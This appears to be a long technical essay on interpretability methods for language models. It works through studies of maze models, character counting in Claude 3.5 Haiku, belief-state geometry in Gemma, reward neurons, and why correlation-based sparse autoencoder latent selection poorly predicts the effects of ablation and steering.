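Stan failed on every maze whose text had more connections than any maze in its training data. When Spies and colleagues instead added the extra connection through a latent, Stan used it in 35% of cases. The results differ because an extra connection in the text lengthens the prompt by four tokens, pushing later tokens into positions for which Stan never learned a proper position vector. Adding the connection through a latent leaves the prompt's length unchanged.

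Stan's attention heads suggest how it misreads long connection lists. Up to about the hundredth token, they attend one and three tokens back from each semicolon. After that, they attend five and seven tokens back, to the cells of the previous connection. A full 5-by-5 maze has 24 connections, or 96 tokens, so the shift comes about where Stan's training lists probably ended. Beyond that point, the heads would copy the wrong connection to each semicolon, and the later blocks would receive a faulty map.

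This intervention is unusual because it reveals an ability that doesn't appear in the model's ordinary behaviour. Stan's later blocks can sometimes work with a maze that its first block can't process. However, each edit adds only one connection, and most of the edits failed. The result is also specific to learned positions. Among the models the researchers trained, only those with rotary positions could solve any mazes with longer texts.

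### From maze models to large language models

The maze study avoids several problems of the Llama experiments. The researchers know every connection in each maze, so they don't have to estimate the variable from the model's behaviour, as Demircan and colleagues partly did when they chose how to average the TD error. They can generate as many mazes as they like and test each connection separately. The models only solve mazes, so the autoencoder has far fewer unrelated features to separate than one trained on general text.

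The same advantages limit what the results show about larger models. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), a study of language models on grid mazes, cites Spies and colleagues as showing that transformers construct causal world models for maze tasks, meaning internal maps that they use to choose a path. That evidence comes from two models trained only on mazes. Llama 3 70B has more than 3,000 times as many parameters and was trained on general text, so it may have many other ways to solve a maze and may not need a separate latent for each connection.

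A connection is also a much simpler variable than a TD error, because it appears in neighbouring tokens of the prompt and one block is enough to collect it. A TD error depends on values that the model has to build up over many episodes. The maze edits are good evidence that a transformer can use a map it has read from its prompt, but they don't test whether it computes and uses a quantity that appears nowhere in the text. They also don't show which search algorithm the model uses, because any algorithm that finds the shortest path would give the same path after a connection is added.

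## Quantities spread over several units: line lengths, belief states and reward signals

In Terry, one of the two maze models, each connection had its own latent, so changing one activation could add or remove a connection. Many quantities have no such latent. A model may divide a number among a group of latents, each active over part of the number's range, or spread it over many entries of the activation vector. The algorithm's prediction then applies only when the whole group is edited, so researchers first have to find the group.

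### Counting characters with a family of latents

Emails, source code and scanned articles often break their lines at a fixed width, and a language model that continues such a text has to predict the breaks. The model receives only tokens, without an image of the page or a count of the characters in each token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks.

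The rule itself is simple. Suppose the current line has $c$ characters so far, the next word needs $w$ more (including the space before it), and the limit is $k$. The model should break the line when

$$c + w > k.$$

In the main example from Gurnee and colleagues, the limit is 50 characters and the unfinished line ends with "also called", after 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so the model should break the line first. In a second version of the text, the next word is "tin", which would bring the line to only 46, so the model should write it on the same line.

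To find $c$ inside Haiku, the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and measured each latent's average activation at each count. The latents came from a crosscoder, a sparse-autoencoder variant that spans several layers. Ten latents in the early layers varied smoothly with the count. Each was active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. At most counts, two neighbouring latents were active together.

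A search for the highest correlation would miss most of this family. If the counts were spread evenly from 0 to 150, a latent active only between 65 and 85 would have zero correlation with the count, because it is inactive at both low and high counts. A latent active only between 130 and 150, at constant strength, would have a correlation of about 0.59. This is almost exactly the correlation of Llama's TD latent, so a correlation of that size can come from a latent that covers only one end of a variable's range. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study on open models, also found latents with hill-shaped responses to position. Automatically written descriptions of these latents often left out their role in counting.

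### A curve instead of a direction

Gurnee and colleagues next averaged the activation vectors at each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which traced a twisting curve within those six dimensions. The ten latents mark positions along the curve, and combinations of two or three neighbouring latents represent the points in between.

The curve helps Haiku compare $c$ and $k$. An attention head compares two vectors through their dot product, which is large when both are long and point the same way. If Haiku stored both numbers as lengths along one direction, the dot product would be proportional to $c \times k$. This product is 2,100 for a line of 42 characters with a limit of 50, and 13,500 for a line of 90 characters with a limit of 150, although the second line still has 60 characters free. A large product therefore wouldn't mean that the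 line is nearly full.

On a curve, the dot product can instead peak where two positions match. The researchers found attention heads that rotate the curve so that each count aligns with a slightly larger line width. These heads respond when the line is almost full, whatever its width.

A linear probe could still predict the count from a single direction, explaining 98.5% of the variance. But an edit along that direction would push the activation vector off the curve instead of moving it to another count. The researchers had started the project with such probes and made little progress until they used the latents to identify which quantities to look for.

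### Why ablating one count latent is a poor test

Most tokens would be unaffected by the ablation, since each latent is inactive over most of the range. Where the latent is active, the result can be misleading. Take two neighbouring latents with peaks at 40 and 50. At a count of 42, let their activations be 0.8 and 0.2, and let later heads read the count as the weighted average of the peaks:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 50}{0.8 + 0.2} = 42.$$

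Ablating the stronger latent leaves only the one at 50. The heads then receive a count of 50, "aluminum" still doesn't fit, and the model breaks the line as before. Ablating the weaker latent leaves only the one at 40. "Aluminum" would then bring the line to 49 characters, so the model writes it. The weaker latent therefore appears to control the decision, while the stronger one, which carries most of the signal, appears to have no effect.

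The real heads may also respond to the strength of the signal. If so, ablating the stronger latent would leave them with a weak signal of the count, and other information might determine the result. Either way, setting one of these latents to zero doesn't set the count to zero, so we can't clearly predict the edit's effect from the algorithm.

### Editing the count as a whole

Gurnee and colleagues edited the subspace that contains the curve. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace. Then $UU^\top x$ is the part of the activation vector inside it, and ablation removes that part:

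$$x' = x - UU^\top x.$$

They did this in a single early layer, and the loss on the next token rose substantially only when that token was a line break.

This pattern fits a model that no longer tracks the number of characters in a line. A 40-character line holds about ten tokens, so roughly one token in eleven is a line break. A model that used only this rate would give a break a probability of 1/11 everywhere. Its loss would be 2.4 at each break but would rise by at most about 0.1 at other tokens. General damage to the model should also make ordinary words harder to predict.

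As a control, the researchers ablated a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. This is a fairly weak control because six random directions in a residual stream as wide as Llama 3 70B's would contain on average 0.07% of the squared length of the activation vector, so removing them changes very little. The difference between line breaks and other tokens is better evidence.

Their second edit changes the count to a chosen value $c$. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation vector at that count, the edit within the subspace is

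$$x' = x + UU^\top(\mu_c - \mu_{42}).$$

This replaces the typical signal for 42 with the typical signal for $c$ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The researchers applied it to the last two tokens of the aluminum prompt in three neighbouring layers. Editing several layers makes it harder for the model to restore the true count from the text, as Terry may have done when connections were removed.

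"Aluminum" needs ten characters with its full stop, so the forecast is that Haiku will write it when the count is 40 or lower and break the line when the count is higher. The switch should be gradual, since even probes trained to read the count were off by about five characters. The researchers' graph for the one prompt shows that changing the count within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

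Running the same sweep on the tin prompt would also be useful. "Tin" needs only four characters with its space, so the break should appear at counts above 46. If an edit just made line breaks more likely, without changing the count, there would be no reason to expect this difference between the words.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the next step of the algorithm, where Haiku computes how many characters remain on the line. Several attention heads contribute to this estimate, because each one alone gives similar outputs for some different distances, such as 5 and 17 characters for one head. Their combined output lies mostly in two dimensions. Ablating those dimensions again affected mainly line breaks, and changing the represented number of remaining characters changed the prediction for the aluminum prompt. Successful edits at two consecutive steps are stronger evidence for the proposed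 algorithm than an edit at one step, because a rival explanation has to account for both.

### Misleading the count through the text

The researchers also tested their account without touching the activations. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In files that record changes to code, they attend instead to the symbol "@@", where it makes sense to restart the count. As the account implies, inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction.

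They then inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions. Haiku had originally given the line break a probability of 0.79, and the line break remained its top prediction after most insertions. A few pairs, mostly ones that also occur in code, disrupted the prediction substantially. Pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to have larger effects.

Code-like symbols might also make Haiku expect a different kind of document, with different line breaks. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because "@@" also misled Haiku when the researchers asked it which of two lines was shorter. Haiku seemed to judge a line's length by the text after the symbol, as it would if its count restarted there.

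### Belief states in a three-state process

The character count is one number, but some algorithms track several probabilities at once. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols and has to infer the state. The best summary of what the observer has learned is the belief state, which gives a probability for each hidden state.

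Suppose the states are A, B and C. Each emits its own letter with probability 0.7 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.15. After each symbol, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. An observer who has seen no symbols gives every state a probability of 1/3.

If the first symbol is "a", Bayes' rule changes the belief to (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The process may then move, so the probability of A at the next step is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.59$. The table continues the calculation.

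| Symbols so far | Belief about the next state (A, B, C) | Probability that the next symbol is a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| a | 0.59, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.47, 0.26, 0.26 |
| a, b | 0.34, 0.48, 0.18 | 0.33, 0.42, 0.25 |
| b, a | 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 | 0.42, 0.33, 0.25 |

The last two rows contain the same symbols in a different order and give different beliefs, so counting symbols isn't enough.

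Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for complete uncertainty. With four states the shape is a tetrahedron, and the general name is a simplex. A network can represent the belief by giving each corner a vector and mixing them:

$$p_A v_A + p_B v_B + p_C v_C.$$

The weights are called barycentric coordinates. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which transformers trained on hidden Markov models developed such shapes in their residual streams.

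Here the algorithm gives exact forecasts for an edit. After a single "a", moving the point to the mirror-image belief (0.21, 0.59, 0.21) should lower the probability of "a" from 0.47 to 0.26 and raise that of "b" from 0.26 to 0.47. Moving it halfway should give both letters a probability of about 0.37. The halfway edit is the better test because it shows whether the model uses graded beliefs or just switches between three modes. Zeroing the weight on A leaves weights that add up to 0.41 rather than 1, so they aren't a belief, and the algorithm gives no forecast unless later layers rescale them.

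### Searching for belief states in ordinary text

Levinson looked for such shapes in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, using an existing autoencoder with 16,384 latents at layer 20. Levinson grouped latents whose decoder directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace, then used a second network to fit a simplex to each group's contribution to the residual stream. Thirteen groups of 4 to 26 latents fitted well, 11 as triangles and two as tetrahedra.

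Levinson first checked the method on a small transformer trained on five hidden processes running at once. The search found a separate group for each process. A group's activity explained between 31% and 89% of the variance in the true belief, with an average of 61%. The test did not cover editing beliefs, though the setup would also have suited that, because the true beliefs are known and the algorithm gives exact forecasts.

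The activations of a group of latents can fill a triangle without representing a belief. For example, three latents could each respond to a different kind of text. Levinson therefore tested whether the position in the simplex predicts Gemma's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior. For comparison, Levinson also divided the latents into random groups. Three of these passed the same screening for shape, but none passed the prediction test.

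Five of the 13 groups passed and none of the three random groups did, but this difference is weak evidence. If five of the 16 groups had passed for reasons unrelated to how Levinson formed them, there would still have been a 29% chance that all three random groups failed. The test was also harder for the random groups, which had 17, 47 and 51 latents, so their best single latent came from a larger pool than in most of the 13 groups. A position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers, so it can easily predict more than a single latent does. Comparing it with the best pair of latents would be fairer.

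### Steering towards a corner

For the causal test, Levinson steered Gemma from one corner of a simplex towards another and let it continue the text. The edits, made at three strengths, covered one token, a short run of tokens or the whole continuation. A second language model judged whether the continuation matched a description of the target corner. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had produced the descriptions through repeated labelling.

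Eight groups had descriptions clear enough for this test. Their scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419, while the random groups scored from 0.150 to 0.358. Only one real group scored higher than all three random ones. Adding almost any direction to the residual stream changes the text, so scores in this range are weak evidence of a belief.

The group with the highest score had six latents, and its corners seemed to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. It was the only group with both a predictive advantage and a steering score, and Levinson treats this combination as the strongest evidence in the study. But the other four groups with a predictive advantage didn't qualify for steering because their corners were too hard to describe, so this was the only group on which the two tests could have agreed.

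The detailed results also fit a switch better than a graded belief. Steering worked between the third-person and first-person corners, with success rates of 0.667 and 0.429, but the judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unedited text. The group predicted better than the best single latent only near the corners. In the interior, where a model that tracks probabilities should differ most from one that picks a mode, the single latent predicted better.

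Ordinary text also has no true belief to compare with. Nobody knows what probability an ideal reader should give to "first-person writing" after half a sentence, or whether that is the right set of hidden states. The algorithm therefore can't produce a number, so the forecast is only that the text should sound more like the description. Levinson acknowledges that the evidence doesn't establish belief tracking and calls for datasets with verifiable labels.

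Researchers could get such labels by putting sequences from a known hidden process into Gemma's prompt. Demircan and colleagues did something similar when they showed Llama a walk through a graph they had designed. Researchers could then calculate the belief after every symbol, look for the latents that represent it, and test a halfway edit against the predicted probabilities.

### Reward signals in single entries of the activation vector

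The reward signals that Xu and colleagues studied in mathematical reasoning are also spread over many units, but each unit is a single entry of the activation vector, not an autoencoder latent. Ablating these units therefore causes no reconstruction error.

To find the value neurons, the researchers trained a probe on the whole vector to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They ranked the entries by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted about as well with 1% of the entries as with all of them, so 1% is enough to read the value, though the other 99% may contain it too.

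Before the model had written anything, the value neurons scored a successful attempt above a failed one about 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing and 62% for question length alone. At the end of an answer, the figure was mostly above 80%. The signal for prediction errors was weaker. Even for large errors alone, the rank correlation averaged 0.28 across layers.

The effect of ablating the top 1% of value neurons varied a lot from layer to layer. The table gives the Qwen model's accuracy on 500 math problems. The unedited model scored 75.2%. The next-token neurons come from a probe trained to predict the next token. Wanda is an existing method that ranks units by importance using both weights and activations.

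| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

With 500 problems, differences of a point or two could be due to chance. The value neurons clearly matter more than any comparison group. The Wanda result in layer 3 shows that removing a few important entries can do serious damage even when they are chosen without searching for reward signals, so random neurons alone would have been too weak a control.

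In layer 2, Xu and colleagues also ablated entries that other studies had singled out as unusually large or influential. Ablating the most harmful of these groups lowered accuracy to 65.8%, a much smaller drop than ablating the value neurons caused. This partly addresses the worry that the value neurons matter only because many of them have large activations. Ablating the value neurons in layer 2 also hardly affected performance on factual questions, but that layer is where the ablation damaged mathematics least. There is no such check for layer 5, where accuracy on mathematics fell to 1.2%, so that drop could reflect a much more general failure.

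### Importance for the task and forecasts from TD learning

These ablations test whether the neurons are important for the task, not whether the model follows a TD algorithm. TD algorithms differ in how they use value estimates. Some use them only during training, to improve a separate rule for choosing actions, so deleting them afterwards should change nothing. Q-learning chooses actions by their values, so without them it would pick at random. Accuracy could therefore stay the same or collapse depending on the algorithm, and a researcher would have to commit to one algorithm before a drop could count as evidence for it.

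The relation between values and errors gives a more specific prediction. Suppose the estimated chance of success is 0.4 after one paragraph, 0.7 after the next, and 0.7 again after the third. The errors are the changes between estimates, 0.3 and 0. If an edit raises only the middle estimate to 0.9, the errors should become 0.5 and −0.2. A general disturbance would be unlikely to raise the first error and lower the second by the same amount.

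In the closest experiment, Xu and colleagues ablated value neurons in early layers of a larger Qwen model and looked at the error signal in later layers. They removed 20% of the entries instead of 1%. In the example they plot, this ablation made the activation of one error neuron in layer 5 lose its original pattern of peaks and troughs, while removing a random 20% left the pattern mostly intact.

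If the ablation had made every value estimate the same, the errors should have become flat until the final answer. The plot couldn't show this clearly because the researchers had rescaled each neuron's activation to the same spread within a response, which gives even a nearly flat signal visible peaks and troughs. The experiment therefore links the two sets of neurons but doesn't test how the value estimates contribute to the errors.

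Xu and colleagues report no edits to the error neurons, but they used a probe on these neurons to guide the model's reasoning. The model wrote four candidates for each paragraph, and an outside program chose the one with the highest predicted error, meaning the largest unexpected improvement. Averaged over three models, accuracy on the math problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% with a random choice among the four. Because the program, not the model, made the choices, the gain shows that the signal is readable and useful for selecting steps, but not that the model uses it. Xu and colleagues list steering the identified neurons as future work.

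## Why correlation does not predict the effect of an edit

The researchers in these experiments mostly picked units by what their activity tracks, then edited them to see what they do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that recorded data generally can't show whether editing a unit that closely tracks a variable will have a large effect. The same records can fit models in which the edit has a large effect, no effect, or the opposite effect.

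### Directions that the prompts never vary

Suppose an activation vector has two entries that are equal on every recorded prompt, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The model's output on these prompts is 1, 2 and 3. All of the following functions fit these records perfectly, whatever the number $t$:

$$F_t(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + t\,(x_2 - x_1).$$

The term in brackets is zero on every recorded prompt, so $t$ has no effect there. The second entry is also perfectly correlated with the output. If a researcher adds 1 to the second entry alone, the output changes by $t$. It rises by 1 if $t = 1$, stays the same if $t = 0$ and falls by 5 if $t = -5$. More prompts of the same kind would not help determine $t$, because the two entries would still change together.

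In general, let $V$ contain all the directions in which the recorded activation vectors differ from one another. Take any vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$ and any recorded activation $a$, and define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - a).$$

On recorded prompts, $x - a$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and $F_\zeta$ gives the same outputs as $F$. If an edit changes the activations by $\bar{u}$ on average, its average effects under $F$ and $F_\zeta$ differ by $\bar{u} \cdot \zeta$. This difference can be any number unless $\bar{u}$ lies in $V$. A correlation, a rank test or a probe fitted to the records therefore can't determine the size or even the sign of the average effect.

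Guo and colleagues checked how often real edits leave $V$. They compared at most eleven prompts at a time, all with the same task, answer and length, and more than 99.9% of the norm of a typical steering edit lay outside $V$. Such small groups of prompts make this almost inevitable. Demircan and colleagues recorded 18,000 vectors from Llama's 8,192-entry stream, so their data could vary in every direction. If it does, the theorem doesn't apply, but a forecast based on correlation could still fail for other reasons.

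### How a probe's forecast can fail

Someone with access to the model's weights can do better than a correlation by calculating the gradient, a list of slopes that gives how fast the output changes with each entry of the activation vector. A single backward pass, which works through the network from output to input, gives all the slopes for a prompt. Multiplying them by an edit $\Delta$ and averaging over prompts gives the edit's first-order effect:

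$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\,[\Delta(x) \cdot \nabla F(x)].$$

A probe's forecast $\rho$ needs only the records. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts the output from the activation vector's component along the latent's decoder direction, then multiplies the line's slope by the edit's average change to that component. Guo and colleagues show that the two forecasts differ by exactly three terms:

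$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e.$$

The term $s$ comes from curvature. Suppose $x$ is either −1 or 1 and the output is $x^3$. The line through the two recorded points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The probe therefore predicts a rise of 1 per unit of steering, while a small edit produces a rise of about 3 per unit, so $s = -2$.

The omitted-variable term $c$ appears when the edited quantity is only correlated with the one that affects the output. In the two-entry example with $t = 1$, the output depends only on the second entry. A probe on the first entry still has a slope of 1, but editing that entry does not change the output, so $c = 1$. A latent that copied the TD error would produce the same gap between the slope and the effect of an edit if Llama's later blocks read the error from somewhere else.

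The last term, $e$, is the covariance between the size of the edit and the slope. Ablations produce it because they remove more from prompts where the latent is more active. Suppose $x$ is 0 or 2 equally often and the output is $x^2/4$. The fitted line has a slope of 0.5, and ablating $x$ to 0 gives an average edit of −1, so the probe predicts a change of −0.5. But the curve's slope is 0 where the edit is 0, and 1 where the edit is −2. Multiplying each edit by its slope gives 0 and −2, so the first-order effect is their average, −1, and $e = -0.5$.

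In this last example, the probe's prediction happens to be correct. Ablation changes the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, an average change of −0.5. The gradient overstates the effect because the slope shrinks as $x$ falls towards 0. A gradient forecast is also an approximation, so researchers have to check it against real edits.

### Forecasts and real edits in four models

Guo and colleagues made this comparison on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using one public autoencoder per model. The models completed short prompts with a single right answer, such as a country's capital, a word's opposite or the sum of two numbers. The output was the log-probability of that answer. The researchers chose latents with FDFI, which scores each latent's importance from recorded activity alone.

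They then set the latents to zero one at a time. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in only 17–35%.

The probe's score looks worse than chance because the researchers counted a forecast of zero as wrong. The probe used only the last token, so it forecast no change for the many latents that were inactive there but active earlier in the prompt. In a separate breakdown, 331 combinations of latent and task had both a probe forecast and a first-order effect large enough to compare. The counts imply that the signs agreed in 217 of them, about two-thirds. So the probe failed partly because it used the wrong token, and partly because a slope across prompts is a poor guide to the effect of an edit. The first problem could also affect the Llama study, because it matched latents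 at the word "pick" although the points appear elsewhere in the text.

The predicted sizes of the effects were further off than their predicted signs. When the researchers steered along the directions FDFI selected, the first-order effect was typically 3–5% of what the probe's slope implied.

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a latent's rank was a poor guide to the effect of ablating it. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first for this task raised the probability to only 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit moved the activations only a quarter as far. The gradient predicted both changes closely. They picked this example afterwards, with a rule that favoured cases where gradients select latents better than FDFI does, so it doesn't indicate how common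 such cases are. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the 23rd latent raised the right answer's probability by only 0.014 and 0.007.

Gradient forecasts work best for small edits. They matched the effects of small steering steps almost exactly, as expected, since a gradient is a local slope. They stayed fairly accurate when the researchers added as much of a latent as its highest recorded activation, but at five times that amount, most forecasts were wrong by more than half. A gradient would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of scaling a latent by −10, as Demircan and colleagues did.

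In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating a set of latents chosen by gradients changed the answer's log-probability on new prompts more than ablating a set chosen by correlation. However, a latent can strongly affect a choice without carrying the TD error, so a test of Q-learning needs a latent that both matches the TD error and affects the choice.

The proof covers any variable, but the percentages come from one layer per model and from tasks that don't require learning from rewards over many episodes. The percentages may differ for a TD error.

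### Keeping the best of thousands of latents

The correlation itself may also be too high, because researchers keep the best match out of many. With $m$ unrelated latents and $n$ independent observations, the highest chance correlation is roughly

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}.$$

In the Two-Step Task, at most about 30 latents varied in each of Llama's 80 blocks, so there were at most about 2,400 candidates. With 6,000 choices, the formula gives about 0.05, far below the TD latent's 0.58.

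But neighbouring steps in a game aren't independent. Demircan and colleagues averaged the TD error over four transitions, so consecutive values share three of their four terms. These averages would have a step-to-step correlation of 0.75 even if the raw errors were unrelated. When they are correlated with an equally smooth latent, 6,000 such values are equivalent to only about 2,200 independent ones. Learned values change even more slowly. If a value and a latent each keep 90% of their previous level at every step, the 6,000 choices are equivalent to about 630 independent ones, and the highest correlation expected by chance rises to 0.16.

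A shared trend is harder to deal with because collecting more runs doesn't remove it. A Q-learner that starts with low expectations has mostly positive errors at first, and these shrink as it learns. A latent that simply weakens as the prompt becomes more repetitive would follow the same downward curve in every run. Suppose the trend makes up a share $p$ of the variance in the TD error and a share $q$ of the variance in the latent, and the rest is unrelated. Their correlation is then

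$$r = \sqrt{pq},$$

so a trend that makes up 58% of each would produce Llama's correlation of 0.58. A steady trend can't explain the latent's jumps after the mid-run changes to the game, but those jumps don't show how much of the 0.58 would remain without the trend.

Guo and colleagues found that prompt length can distort results on ordinary tasks too. When they pooled all the prompts in a task, differences between groups with different answers or lengths typically made up 63–82% of a probe's slope. They therefore compared prompts only within groups that had the same answer and length.

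### Held-out runs and substitute variables

The simplest way to correct for picking the best of many latents is to choose the latent on one half of the runs and report its correlation on the other half. Guo and colleagues did something similar, using 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 to evaluate them. In a game, each run has to stay entirely in one half, because neighbouring steps of a run are too alike. Splitting the runs corrects the inflated correlation but doesn't remove any trend that both halves share.

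To test for a shared trend, researchers can pair each run's latents with the TD errors from a different run and repeat the entire search, including keeping the best latent. The swapped errors have the same smoothness and general decline but no longer correspond to the events in the text. A few hundred such searches would show how high the best correlation gets without a real match. Shuffling individual steps would also destroy the smoothness, so the resulting threshold would be too low.

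The Grid World would be a good place to compare Llama's latents with a different agent's errors. All 50 agents there learned the same task, so their errors probably declined in much the same way. If the latents matched another agent's errors nearly as well as the right agent's, most of the reported correlation of 0.75 or more would reflect a common learning curve.

If there are too few runs to swap, researchers can simulate the variable by running Q-learning on invented rewards for games of the same length, or by generating random series with the same trend and smoothness. A latent that matches the real errors no better than it matches these substitutes is a poor candidate for an edit.

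### Autoencoders with random directions

Researchers also need to know whether training the autoencoder contributed to the match. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions scored only 3–8% lower at predicting a concept from the five most useful latents. Replacing a model's activations with reconstructions from a frozen version harmed the model's predictions only modestly more than using reconstructions from a fully trained one. Another version, whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points, reconstructed activations about as well as a fully trained autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) reports that the frozen versions also performed comparably in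 causal editing.

Random directions can match a variable because each of them picks up a little of everything that varies in the activations. Suppose a share $p$ of the variance in the activation vector follows the TD error, and the rest is spread over many other directions. A typical random direction then has a correlation of about $\sqrt{p}$ with the TD error. The best of 16,384 random directions is roughly four times as well aligned as a typical one, which gives

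$$r_{\text{best}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{16p}{1 + 15p}}.$$

For $p = 0.03$, this is about 0.58. An untrained autoencoder can therefore produce a respectable correlation when just 3% of the variance follows the variable. That share could well be higher in a narrow game, where little else changes from one prompt to the next. The calculation doesn't show that the match in the Llama autoencoders was this easy to find, because they had far fewer active latents to choose from. Repeating the search with an untrained autoencoder would take little compute, and a trained latent that correlates only slightly better than the best untrained one is probably a mixture of many quantities.

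### Matched latents that do nothing

Ablating a latent can have no effect even when its direction is almost exactly right. Bal (2026) showed this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy network whose true features are known. The network squeezes 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained autoencoders on its activations, matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the closest decoder direction, and ablated that latent. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matched latents never became active when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a degraded autoencoder, this was true of 17.

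Some of these failures come from pairs of features that share a dimension. Suppose feature A adds 1 to the activation and feature B subtracts 1. A latent with direction +1 is active for A but not for B, because B gives it an input of −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. Bal's similarity measure ignored the sign, so the latent counted as a perfect match for both features. Ablating it does nothing when B is present, but adding a negative multiple of its direction still produces B. Bal found five pairs like this, where ablation had exactly zero effect but steering worked well.

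Llama's TD latent can't be inert in this way on every prompt, because Demircan and colleagues chose it based on its activity. But if good and bad surprises form such a pair, subtracting the direction of a latent for good surprises might make the model act as if an outcome had been worse than expected.

Bal also looked for 83 concepts in a public autoencoder for GPT-2. Only seven had a matching latent, and one of those latents was inert. Seven is too few to estimate how often matching latents are inert in real models.

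A larger study of real models is more encouraging. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated latents that respond to a single word and its variants, where it is easy to tell what a latent should match. The ablations significantly lowered the model's score for the matching word in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder.

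Many of the effects were small, though. A latent for a content noun lowered the word's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) by 0.063 on average, which reduces the word's odds by about 6% if the other scores stay the same. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41%.

The results also depended on which family of autoencoders Cho and colleagues used. With LlamaScope, a public set for Llama models, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time, apparently because the model could recover it from other information. Latents from two other families were harder to replace. The researchers found that the activation function alone couldn't explain this difference, so differences in training are a likely cause. A failed ablation in one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a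 variable, and it is worth repeating the ablation with an autoencoder trained differently.

### Value-like and function-like latents

Some latents affect the output strongly, but in a different direction each time. Hoang and colleagues distinguish "value-like" latents, which carry a fixed piece of information such as the country a city is in, from "pointer-like" latents, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. For example, a pointer-like latent might help the model copy whatever word followed an earlier phrase.

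They studied Gemma-2-2B with three types of autoencoder. To find function-like latents, they gave the model four tasks: copying random words, looking up labels, applying made-up rules and translating. They kept latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples the model got right. A latent that is active almost every time carries little information about which answer is correct, so a search for correlations with the answer could easily miss it.

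These latents were still important. In one type of autoencoder, ablating nine of them at the last token reduced accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of nine latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

Hoang and colleagues then ablated each latent separately in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the scores for all possible next tokens. Of the 239 function-like latents they had selected across the tasks and autoencoders, 159 produced changes that fitted none of their categories. Of the other 80, 74 had diffuse effects and only three pushed the output in one consistent direction. It makes sense that consistent effects were rare, since copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise the scores of different words.

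The value-like latents came from a task about which countries cities are in. Among those with enough data, 14–36% had effects confined to a few directions, depending on the autoencoder. Here too, few latents (25 of 10,632) had effects in a single consistent direction. The researchers chose these latents differently, by looking for ones useful in interchange interventions, which may explain some of the contrast.

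A latent that carries a TD error should be function-like, because the same error has opposite effects depending on which action the learner has just taken. In the two-option game, an error $\delta$ changes the value of the last action by $\alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is now the learning rate. The log-odds of choosing L, meaning $\ln[P(L)/P(R)]$, therefore change by

$$+\beta\alpha\delta \ \text{ after L}, \qquad -\beta\alpha\delta \ \text{ after R}.$$

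With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 3$ as before, an error of 1 changes the log-odds by 1.5. If both options start equal, the probability of L rises from 0.50 to 0.82 after L, or falls to 0.18 after R.

If the learner has taken both actions equally often and the errors are similar, these effects cancel out. A researcher who averaged the effect on L over all prompts would conclude that the latent does nothing, although it strongly affects every choice. Measuring the log-odds of repeating the last action avoids this, because a positive error should always raise them. In a game with several states, the comparison also has to use a choice in the state where the error occurred, because an error in an action's value at one fruit gives no direct information about the best action at the other.

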